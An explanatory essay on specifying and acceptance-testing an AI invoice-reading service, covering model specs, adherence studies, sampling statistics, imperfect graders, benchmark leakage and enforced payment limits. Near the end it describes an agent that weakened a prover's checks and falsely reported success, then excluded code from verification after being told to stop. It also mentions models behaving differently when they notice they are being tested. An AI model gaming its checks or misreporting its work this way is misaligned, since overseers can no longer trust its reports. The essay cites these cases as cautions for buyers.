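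A definition can also fail by being too vague, or precise in the wrong way. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it writes its public rules for model behaviour, offers a good drafting test, which is whether one reader can write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. The parties to the invoice contract could try this in an afternoon by giving two clerks the draft and the same hundred awkward invoices. OpenAI also adds worked examples close to the boundary of a rule. The contract could do the same with an annex of twenty difficult invoices and their correct totals, including the one with the $500 balance, which would settle many disputes in advance.

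A specification can also be precise in the wrong place. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found an example in an earlier version of OpenAI's rules. One rule, on preventing imminent harm, told the model to offer a disclaimer and generic advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR failed the test, although CPR would have prevented the harm, because the grading model applied the rule's wording and missed its purpose. A clause requiring the output to match an invoice image exactly would create the same problem, since "1340.00" would count as an error if the supplier had printed "$1,340".

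### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Many vendors skip all this in their sales documents and give a score on a benchmark, a standard public set of test cases. A contract might state that the model "achieves 98.5% on" some collection of invoices. One problem is that this statement describes a test the vendor has already run, so it stays true however badly the service reads the customer's own invoices. The other problem comes from how learned models are trained.

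D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training method underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back test data but behave differently elsewhere. The test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they can't distinguish a model that learned the intended pattern from one that learned a shortcut. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training. The researchers trained sets of models that differed only in those numbers. In one set, which graded eye photographs for diabetic damage, the models performed about equally on the usual test images but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

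Suppose two invoice models both misread 1.5% of a test set. One has learned to take the figure beside the word "total", and the other has learned to take the last figure on the page. In the test set, these are nearly always the same figure. Then suppliers who send 6% of the customer's invoices start printing a customer number at the bottom. The first model's error rate doesn't change, but the second model misreads every one of those invoices, so its error rate rises to about 7.4%, or 3,700 invoices a month. If both vendors had promised only 98.5% accuracy on the test set, neither would be in breach of contract.

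A large language model of 2026 is less likely to learn such a crude shortcut, because it has trained on far more varied documents than the models of 2020, but the underlying difficulty remains. One reason OpenAI gives for its models departing from its rules is that a model can give right answers in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in new situations. Results can also depend on the form of the question. Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.213 lower for requests that pushed it to break the rule than for plain requests, while the scores of two Claude models hardly changed. A buyer who saw only the scores for plain requests would have missed this difference.

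D'Amour and colleagues recommended stress tests aimed at the behaviour a particular use requires, and all three kinds they describe apply easily to invoices. The parties can report errors separately for each large supplier, because a good average can hide frequent errors on one supplier's invoices. They can test blurred or tilted scans. They can also change one thing that shouldn't matter, such as the position of the total on the page, and see whether the reading changes. This last test would have exposed the second model before anyone signed. A benchmark score can still help the customer choose which products to try, but the contract should promise a rate on the customer's own invoices.

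### ISO/IEC 25010 and 25059

A buyer might hope to cite an international standard instead of writing a specification. ISO/IEC 25010, the general standard for software quality, divides quality into characteristics such as reliability, security and functional suitability, and divides those into subcharacteristics. One of these, functional correctness, is roughly whether a product gives right results with the precision its users need.

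ISO/IEC 25059 adapts that scheme to AI. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, it adds six sub-characteristics and redefines functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". The additions include robustness, transparency and intervenability (whether an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm).

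According to its official abstract, ISO/IEC 25059 provides a common vocabulary and a checklist for whether a set of requirements is complete (ISO/IEC, 2023). It works well as a checklist. For example, the invoice terms above don't mention whether a clerk can stop a batch of wrong totals before the payments go out, and a drafter who reached "intervenability" on the list would notice the omission. But the standard sets no permitted error rate and doesn't define an error for any particular product, so a vendor that promises to "conform to ISO/IEC 25059" guarantees almost nothing about how many totals will be right.

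The standard is also about to change. ISO members have finished voting on a draft second edition to replace the 2023 one, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the entry for the European version, gives July 2027 as the publication date. The companion guidance on evaluating AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2024) issued as a technical specification, is due for revision too. A contract that cites either document should name the edition.

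Regulations don't fully specify a model's behaviour either. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents and had three language models judge whether an AI system could obey or break each one in a single response. They judged that it could for 68.0% of the obligations in AI companies' own behaviour documents but only 25.4% of those in financial conduct regulation, mostly because regulators address firms. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty concerns how the provider designs the system, and a clause promising compliance with it leaves most of the model's behaviour unspecified.

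### The laboratories' own rules

The documents that scored 68.0% were OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which come closer to a specification of behaviour than anything else the model companies publish. In the Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI's hard rules override developers' instructions, which override users' instructions. It also sets defaults that developers or users can change. Anthropic replaced its constitution with a new version in January 2026 and describes it as a detailed account of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and the reasons for them.

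Parts of these documents are easy to check. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes OpenAI's own test suite, gives an example in which a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user then asks for three. Under the Model Spec, the developer's instruction takes priority, so the response passes only if it is one haiku. An invoice vendor that builds on an OpenAI model depends on the same rule when it instructs the model to return only a total.

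Other parts leave far more to judgment, and the latest revision may have increased their share. OpenAI announced the revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care. It also retired most of the detailed guidance on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Style rules are often the easiest to check, and Ahmed and colleagues had found it straightforward to grade an earlier one that kept most refusals to a sentence. A contract needs examples for difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version much like the old one but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

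### How closely models follow them

Guo and Wolfe tested how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec in 596 short conversations, with another OpenAI model as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute figures too seriously, because the conversations aren't weighted by importance or by how often they come up in use. The prompts are also everyday ones that don't try to trick the model.

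Ahmed and colleagues considered it a minimum standard that a company's model should satisfy the company's own rules, as judged by another copy of the model. Anthropic's model did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The Google figure deserves little weight because it is based on 2022 rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

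Rhodes and Singer, of the company Confidential Core AI, asked models four questions about each of the strictest rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules in 58 of 160 answers, or 36.2%. A Claude Sonnet model broke Anthropic's in 3 of 87 answers, and a Claude Haiku model in none of 88. The same Claude models broke OpenAI's strict rules in about 19% of answers, so much of the difference comes from the documents. GPT-4o is also at a disadvantage because it came out sixteen months before the version of the Model Spec used in the test. On a smaller set of the same questions, the newer GPT-5.5 broke the strict rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

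For anyone drafting a contract, the more useful results show that the figures depend on how violations are counted and which model judges them, even when the answers stay the same. Rhodes and Singer also counted the rules that GPT-4o broke at least once across four questions. It failed 70.7% of the rules by that count, almost twice the share of answers that broke a rule. When they used different judges on a sample of the answers, the violation rate was 35.0% with Anthropic's model, 22.5% with Google's and 42.5% with OpenAI's. The ranking of the models hardly changed. A buyer can therefore use such tests to choose between models, but a contract that promised "at most 30% violations" without naming the judge would let both sides claim they were right.

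The models in these three studies are all well behind the best of late 2026. Anthropic reports that its later Claude Opus 5 scores "particularly high" on adherence to the constitution. *Constitutional Adherence* describes a method in which one model invents situations where the constitution asks for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do, and each conversation gets a score from −3 to +3. The scores are good for comparing Claude models with each other, but they don't show the share of cases in which a model follows the constitution.

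Newer models are also harder to test because they often notice that they are in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) recounts that Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. Test awareness matters a good deal for a promise about honesty or restraint, because the measured rate may differ from the rate in use. It hardly matters for reading totals, where a model has little to gain from behaving differently in a test.

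### Why a statement of intent is not a warranty

Neither company presents its document as a description of what customers will get. OpenAI cautioned in March 2026 that publishing the Model Spec does not mean its models already follow it perfectly. It aims the text up to three months ahead of the present, so the models are behind it on some points by design. According to Newsroom America, the company repeated in October that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) likewise warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

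A warranty is a promise about the product, but a company that publishes an aim promises at most to pursue it. OpenAI's documentation warranty probably would not help a customer whose model fell short of the Model Spec. Even if an arbitrator agreed that the Spec is documentation because OpenAI makes it public, OpenAI has stated publicly that its models fall short of the Spec, so a model that does so is behaving as OpenAI described. The documents that set out such aims also lack most of what the invoice terms contain, including a permitted rate, a population and a person who decides disputes, and the company can rewrite them at any time, as OpenAI did in October.

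Giving legal force to documents that specify a model's behavior might make them worse. Chan, who wants developers to report regularly on how well their models follow these documents, concedes that the pressure to show good results could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. Liability for every departure would presumably add to that pressure. The Model Spec is more useful to buyers as a frank statement of OpenAI's aims than it would be if lawyers removed everything the models might get wrong.

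Chan also suggests that companies building products on these models should perhaps publish their own specifications, since they know their field better and have more reason to be specific. The invoice vendor can turn the general aim that a model should express uncertainty into a testable term by specifying that the service declines illegible scans and that every guess counts as a serious error.

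## Acceptance testing with a sample of cases

Now that the vendor and customer agree on what counts as a misread invoice, the customer has to find out how often the service misreads one. In a conventional acceptance test, a single reproducible failure can justify rejecting the product. Developers apply much the same rule to AI models that write code. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a model's fix counts only if it passes every test for that bug (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

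That rule can't work for a promise that allows 2% errors. To learn the exact rate, the customer would have to pay clerks to read all 50,000 invoices. At $2 each, that would cost $100,000 a month, which is five times the fee and more than the $40,000 the errors cost. So the clerks check a sample instead, and both sides accept that it will sometimes give the wrong result.

Manufacturers have used sampling to decide whether to accept purchased parts since around the Second World War. The buyer draws items at random from a batch, counts the defective ones and returns the batch if there are too many. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on the method, mentions that it can also be used on billing records. It suits software that reads invoices because such software, unlike a tax calculator, is expected to make some errors.

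### What a clean sample shows

The simplest result to interpret is a sample with no errors at all. If the service misreads a share p of all invoices, it reads each one correctly with probability 1 − p, and it reads all of a random sample of n correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

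(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 149 invoices finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.99% at 95% confidence. With 148 invoices the bound is just over 2%, so 149 is the smallest error-free sample that supports a 2% limit.

The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Testing a limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. The invoice contract also limits serious errors to 0.2%, and testing that limit takes about 1,500 invoices without a serious error. For a failure that must happen less than once in a million cases, the customer would need about three million cases without one, so assurance against rare catastrophes must come from other kinds of evidence.

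Here, "95% confidence" describes the test method. If a customer tested twenty services that each misread exactly 2% of invoices, it should expect about one of them to produce a clean sample. A clean sample does not mean that the service has a 95% chance of misreading fewer than 2% of invoices.

The vendor has good reason to refuse a test that requires the service to read 149 invoices without an error. A service that misreads only 1% of invoices, half the permitted rate, would pass just 22% of the time.

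### A rule that allows some errors

A fairer test uses a larger sample and lets the service make some errors. Suppose clerks check 1,000 invoices and the service passes if it has misread 12 or fewer. Twelve is the highest number that still supports the 2% limit, because the 95% bound is 1.94% after 12 errors and 2.06% after 13. The chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 to 12 errors:

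P(pass) = Σ (from i = 0 to 12) C(1000, i) p^i (1 − p)^(1000 − i)

where C(1000, i) is the number of ways to choose i invoices from 1,000. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that this kind of calculation assumes a batch much larger than the sample. A sample of 1,000 from 50,000 meets that condition comfortably.

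A service with an error rate of exactly 2% passes about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% passes about 79% of the time. A service with a rate of 1.5% passes only about 27% of the time, even though it is well within the promised limit. The table compares this rule with the clean-sample test and two larger tests.

| Invoices checked | Passes with | Cost at $2 each | Chance of passing at a true 1% | At 1.5% | At 2% |
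|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | no errors | $298 | 22% | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 12 or fewer | $2,000 | 79% | 27% | 4% |
| 1,570 | 22 or fewer | $3,140 | 95% | 43% | 5% |
| 7,400 | 128 or fewer | $14,800 | over 99% | 95% | 5% |

The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a service bad enough to reject, and the seller's risk is the chance of rejecting one good enough to accept. The parties have to specify which error rates count as "good" and "bad". According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary risks are 10% for the buyer and 5% for the seller. If "good" means 1% and "bad" means 2%, the 1,570-invoice test limits both risks to 5%.

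With a fixed sample, a stricter pass mark lowers the buyer's risk and raises the seller's. Only a larger sample reduces both, and it must be larger the closer together the good and bad error rates are. Telling 1% from 2% takes 1,570 invoices, while telling 1.5% from 2% takes about 7,400. A vendor can avoid most of that extra testing by promising an error rate well above the one it expects to achieve. To have a 95% chance of passing the 1,000-invoice test, its true error rate needs to be about 0.8%.

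The parties may also disagree about who should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear. With a limit of 12 errors, the vendor has to show that its error rate is below 2%. The vendor might instead propose a limit of 28, so that the customer has to show that the rate is above 2%. A service at exactly 2% would then fail only about 3% of the time, but one at 3% would pass about 40% of the time, and its extra errors would cost the customer $20,000 a month. The obvious compromise is a limit of 20, which is 2% of the sample. With this limit, a 1.5% service passes 92% of the time, a 3% service passes only 3% of the time, and a service at exactly 2% passes slightly more often than it fails. This is probably the most sensible choice for many contracts, but a pass would no longer show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

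The clerks can save some work by checking the sample in two stages. In one example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer who would check 134 items in a single stage instead starts with 88, accepts the batch if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the buyer checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the total number of defects is four or fewer. A batch with 5% defects has about an 8% chance of being accepted under either plan. For a batch with 1% defects, the two-stage plan requires checking only about 106 items on average.

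A vendor that fails the test will usually want to retake it. If it can take the 1,000-invoice test five times, with fresh invoices each time, a service with an error rate of exactly 2% has about a 17% chance of passing at least once. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the vendor to show what it changed before each retest.

### How model evaluations treat uncertainty

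A buyer can't count on a published evaluation to use random sampling, uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their cases. Many more relied at least partly on whatever data was convenient. These percentages are approximate, because the reviews required some judgment and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read separately. The review covered research papers, not vendors' sales documents, which may well be worse.

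Even when an evaluation has error bars, they may be too narrow. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend using the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead, each of which takes one line of code.

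The usual formula for a confidence interval is less reliable at the low error rates that contracts deal with. A service that misreads 2% of invoices has about a 13% chance of making no errors in a sample of 100. The formula then gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, while the exact 95% upper bound is about 3%. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide for general use, because they contain the true value more often than the stated confidence level requires. This matters less in a contract, since a customer paying for 95% confidence wants at least 95%.

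An error bar can describe uncertainty about a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which draws on results from 22 language models, separates the two. Intervals for the wider population are wider, because a different choice of questions would have given a different score. For some pairs of models, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant for the fixed questions but not for the wider population. An invoice customer cares only about accuracy on the wider population, since it already knows the totals on its test invoices. A vendor can report the narrower interval honestly, but that interval understates the uncertainty about the accuracy the customer cares about.

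Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations in early 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Errors that come in clusters

The figures for the acceptance rule assume that errors on different invoices are independent. Suppose the customer picks 100 suppliers and takes ten invoices from each. Each supplier uses one layout, so a model that misreads one of its invoices will probably misread others. The correlation between errors on invoices from the same supplier measures this tendency. It is 0 if an error on one invoice makes errors on the supplier's other invoices no more likely, and 1 if the model always gets a supplier's invoices all right or all wrong.

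With m invoices per supplier and a correlation of r, the variance of the measured error rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If m is 10 and r is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 1,000 invoices provide only as much information as 357 unrelated ones. The expected number of errors stays the same, but the count varies more between samples. A service with an error rate of exactly 2% would then pass the 12-error test roughly 15% of the time instead of 4%. If the customer had taken 100 invoices from each of ten suppliers, the sample would provide only as much information as 48 unrelated invoices.

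The simplest remedy is to draw the 1,000 invoices at random from the whole month's 50,000. The original figures then hold for that month's error rate, however much the errors cluster. They do not hold for a later month with different suppliers. If the customer has to sample by supplier, it should take a few invoices from each of many suppliers. Two from each of 500 suppliers would estimate the error rate about as precisely as 833 unrelated invoices.

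Repeated runs are another source of false precision. If a vendor runs 1,000 invoices ten times each, the 10,000 results still cover only 1,000 different cases. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, cites earlier work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated sampling were sometimes more than three times the ones usually reported. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many cases. Statisticians have a standard correction for clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals also miss the true value too often when the sample is small.

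### When the grader makes mistakes

Somebody also has to decide whether the service read each sampled invoice correctly. The contract's two clerks can check totals quickly. Grading a contract summary or a long support conversation takes much more time, so developers often have a language model do it.

Even a good grader can overstate a low error rate. Suppose the grader catches 90% of misread invoices and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. If the service misreads 2% of invoices, the measured error rate will be 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.8%, and more than a third of the flagged invoices will be correct. The overstatement grows as the service improves, because more of its invoices are correct and can be wrongly flagged. At a true error rate of 1%, the measured rate is about 1.9%, and grading errors cut the chance of passing the 12-error test from 79% to about 6%.

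Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the distortion depends on the true error rate. For the grader in this example, missed errors and false alarms cancel out when the service misreads about 9% of invoices. The grader understates the error rate when it is above 9% and overstates it when it is below. Most contracts will involve error rates well below 9%.

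The parties can correct for this with a formula from 1978, first used for imperfect medical and screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in terms of failure rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader flags 2.78% of the invoices a service processes, and it flags 90% of incorrect invoices and 1% of correct ones. The service's error rate is then (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 2%. But the parties can only estimate the grader's two rates from a sample that people have also graded. If the grader wrongly flags 5 of 500 correct invoices in that sample, its measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Putting those two values into the formula gives an error rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.7%, which does not settle whether the service meets a 2% limit.

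A model grader therefore saves less human work than it seems to. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when a corrected model grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, the grader in this example would cut the number of invoices people must read by only about a quarter, even if it graded an unlimited number for free. They also checked seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, was accurate enough. Newer models should do better, but a grader has to be very accurate to help test a very accurate service. If the service is 98% accurate, a grader that makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers has to be right a little over 98% of the time to save any human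 work.

The correction works worst for weak graders. It becomes unstable when its denominator is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If a grader flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.5, which doubles any error in the reported rate.

Some graders whose accuracy has been measured are much too inaccurate to test a 2% error limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of how well AI models review scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar and compared its judgements with human labels on 164 pairs. It recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. That was accurate enough for the study, but a grader that wrongly flagged 3 in 94 correct invoices would report an error rate of over 3% for a service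 that made no mistakes. The study also had to assume that the grader was equally reliable across all 65,704 pairs of interest. That assumption may well be false for an invoice grader, particularly if the grader and the service use the same underlying model and misread the same smudged invoices.

A grader can also miss nearly all defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drinks, which had an automatic quality check. The check failed none of the 100 conversations in one test batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the check was catching at most about 13% of such defects. The correction formula doesn't help in that case, because the reported rate is zero whether the true rate is low or high.

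The cause was how the system handled the grading model's findings, rather than a weak model. The model had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. However, it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about orders and confirmations under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use those scores and looked only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. This is one small company's system, and others may have connected their graders properly. A customer can test for the fault with little effort by planting 50 invoices with known wrong totals among those that go to the grader. If the whole procedure reports all 50, it probably misses no more than about 6% of errors.

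The answer key may be wrong too. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct work. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. Invoice totals are far easier to get right than software tests, but if the acceptance test has a 2% error limit, a key with 1% wrong totals uses up half of it even if the service makes no errors.

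### Leaked tests and tuned models

Everything so far assumes that the service has not seen the test, which is increasingly untrue of public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly available models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them continue writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with the official solutions, and copied a typo, "examble", in one of them.

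When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the Baidu model's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh because the model could presumably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Two of the other models lost about 1.5 points or less, so leakage is not inevitable.

A vendor can also tune a model to a test without training on the test questions, for example by training it on very similar ones. The same researchers compared two models on 89 coding tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may have been harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop. Still, a buyer who relied on the original scores would have overestimated how well both models do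 on slightly different tasks.

A customer with its own invoices should test on ones that arrived after the vendor finished building the version under test, and keep the correct totals to itself. Any examples the vendor needs to set up the service should be left out of the test. If the service fails, the next test should use new invoices, because the vendor has now seen the old ones. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST launched a programme that uses a similar method for AI models more generally, testing them on data their developers can't see.

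Keeping the test invoices secret does not help if they differ from the ones the service will read in use. A manager who picks 1,000 invoices from a convenient folder may get only clean scans from three large suppliers. The sample should come from all the invoices the promise covers, over a full month, since the mix may differ between the first week and month end. The result applies only to the version tested and the invoices of that period, so the contract should also provide for repeat tests after delivery.

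It also helps if the vendor doesn't know in advance which invoices count, because it could run those at a more expensive setting or have its staff check the totals. To prevent this, the customer can let the service read a month of ordinary invoices and choose the 1,000 afterwards. The vendor will then worry that the customer might choose the hardest ones. To settle this, they can number the invoices and have a computer draw a random sample using a starting number that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery held after the month ends.

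## Limits and guarantees that do not depend on sampling

A vendor can promise that a service will never pay a supplier $900,000 by mistake if an ordinary program between the model and the bank refuses any payment above a set amount. Testing a practical number of invoices could not establish this. The promise depends instead on the program, which somebody wrote from a specification, and it holds however often the model misreads a total.

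### Limits in the code around the model

Suppose the invoice service also begins to pay suppliers, under rules the customer sets. The service may pay only into bank accounts the customer has approved, and at most $20,000 a day to any one supplier. A clerk must approve every payment above $5,000. The model proposes each payment, and a separate program checks the proposal against the rules before it sends any money. Even if every proposal were wrong, the customer could not overpay any one supplier by more than $20,000 a day.

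A conventional guarantee works again here. If the service pays a supplier $20,001 in a day, that is a defect, and nobody has to count errors or argue about confidence bounds. The customer can also test the program without the model by sending it invented proposals, such as a payment of $5,000.01, a negative amount, or two large payments at the same instant.

A vendor can also prove that such rules hold for every possible proposal. Amazon's cloud business does something similar for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. According to the website of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a reference version of Cedar, then check whether the working code gives the same results on the same inputs.

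The payment rules do not prevent ordinary errors. If the service reads $1,340 as $1,840, it overpays an approved supplier by $500, and the payment is still below both limits. The approval rule guarantees that a clerk approves each payment it covers, but not that the clerk checks the payment against the scan. If 3% of invoices exceed $5,000, the clerk has about 70 payments to approve each working day, nearly all of them correct, and may soon stop opening the scans.

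The model must also be unable to change or bypass the limits. An instruction never to pay more than $5,000 is not an enforced limit, because models sometimes break instructions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software while a separate program, the prover, checked it. When one agent could not get its code past the prover, it added commands that made the prover accept the failing points without proof, and reported success. After Philipp banned this in the agent's written instructions, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the check. A buyer should therefore ask whether the model has the bank password or can edit the program that enforces the rules.

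### Valid formats and constrained decoding

Vendors can also guarantee the format of an output. For example, a customer's accounting software might expect each result in JSON, a common data format, with a number in a field called "total". Vendors enforce a formal description of the format, called a schema, by using constrained decoding, which blocks invalid text as the model generates it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how this changes the model's choice of each token. A small program called a parser works out, from the text so far, which tokens could come next in a valid result. The software sets the model's scores for all the others to minus infinity and then converts the scores into probabilities:

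probability of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. It then picks one of the remaining tokens, the parser moves on, and the process repeats until the result is complete. The software can work out the permitted tokens once for each schema, so the check adds almost no delay.

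Constrained decoding can force a model to guess when its input is unclear. Suppose the model has written "1" and is reading a smudged second digit. It assigns probabilities of about 75% to "?", 15% to "8" and 10% to "3". The schema allows only digits, so the software blocks the question mark, and the probabilities become 60% for "8" and 40% for "3". The customer probably receives $1,840, correctly formatted, with no sign that a question mark was the model's most likely output. A schema for the invoice contract should therefore also allow an empty value, so that the service can decline to give an amount.

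*ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding as sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint. The decoder ensures this by returning only strings that pass the check. The guarantee applies to finished results, so a response that reaches its length limit may still be incomplete.

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Structured Outputs* promises that the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". A customer whose results repeatedly lack a required field should therefore have a good claim under OpenAI's documentation warranty.

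Output in a valid format can still often be wrong. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well models extract data from PDF files, found that in one field of business 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed. Enforcing the format can even cause errors in small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave small models simple problems in areas such as arithmetic and logic. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. When the software enforced a schema, every output was valid but only 11.0% of answers were right.

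Ray also had a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would accept.

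The effect varied even among small models, and one did better when the format was enforced. A large model has more capacity to spare, so it may lose little or nothing. Ray's remedy lets the model work out its answer freely and puts it into the required format afterwards. A buyer can run the acceptance test with the format enforced, as it will be in use.

### Outputs that anyone can check

Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. If an invoice lists goods for $1,200 and tax of $140, a program can add them up and reject a total of $1,840. It would not catch the error if the model also listed last month's unpaid balance of $500 as a charge, because the three figures add up to $1,840. A second benchmark, also named *ExtractBench* (2026), requires a system to return the page and a box around the place where it found each value, so a clerk can compare the total with the right part of the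 scan in a few seconds.

A mathematical proof can be checked completely. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read overnight, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

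They could do this without trusting Claude. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program, checks whether the rules of logic permit each step. It would reject a single invalid step in 17 million lines, whoever or whatever had written it.

The communities first confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which was easy because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is identical to the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

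A checked proof guarantees that a theorem is true, but it may not help anyone understand why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers. So far, it reduces the result to thirteen numbered hypotheses and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

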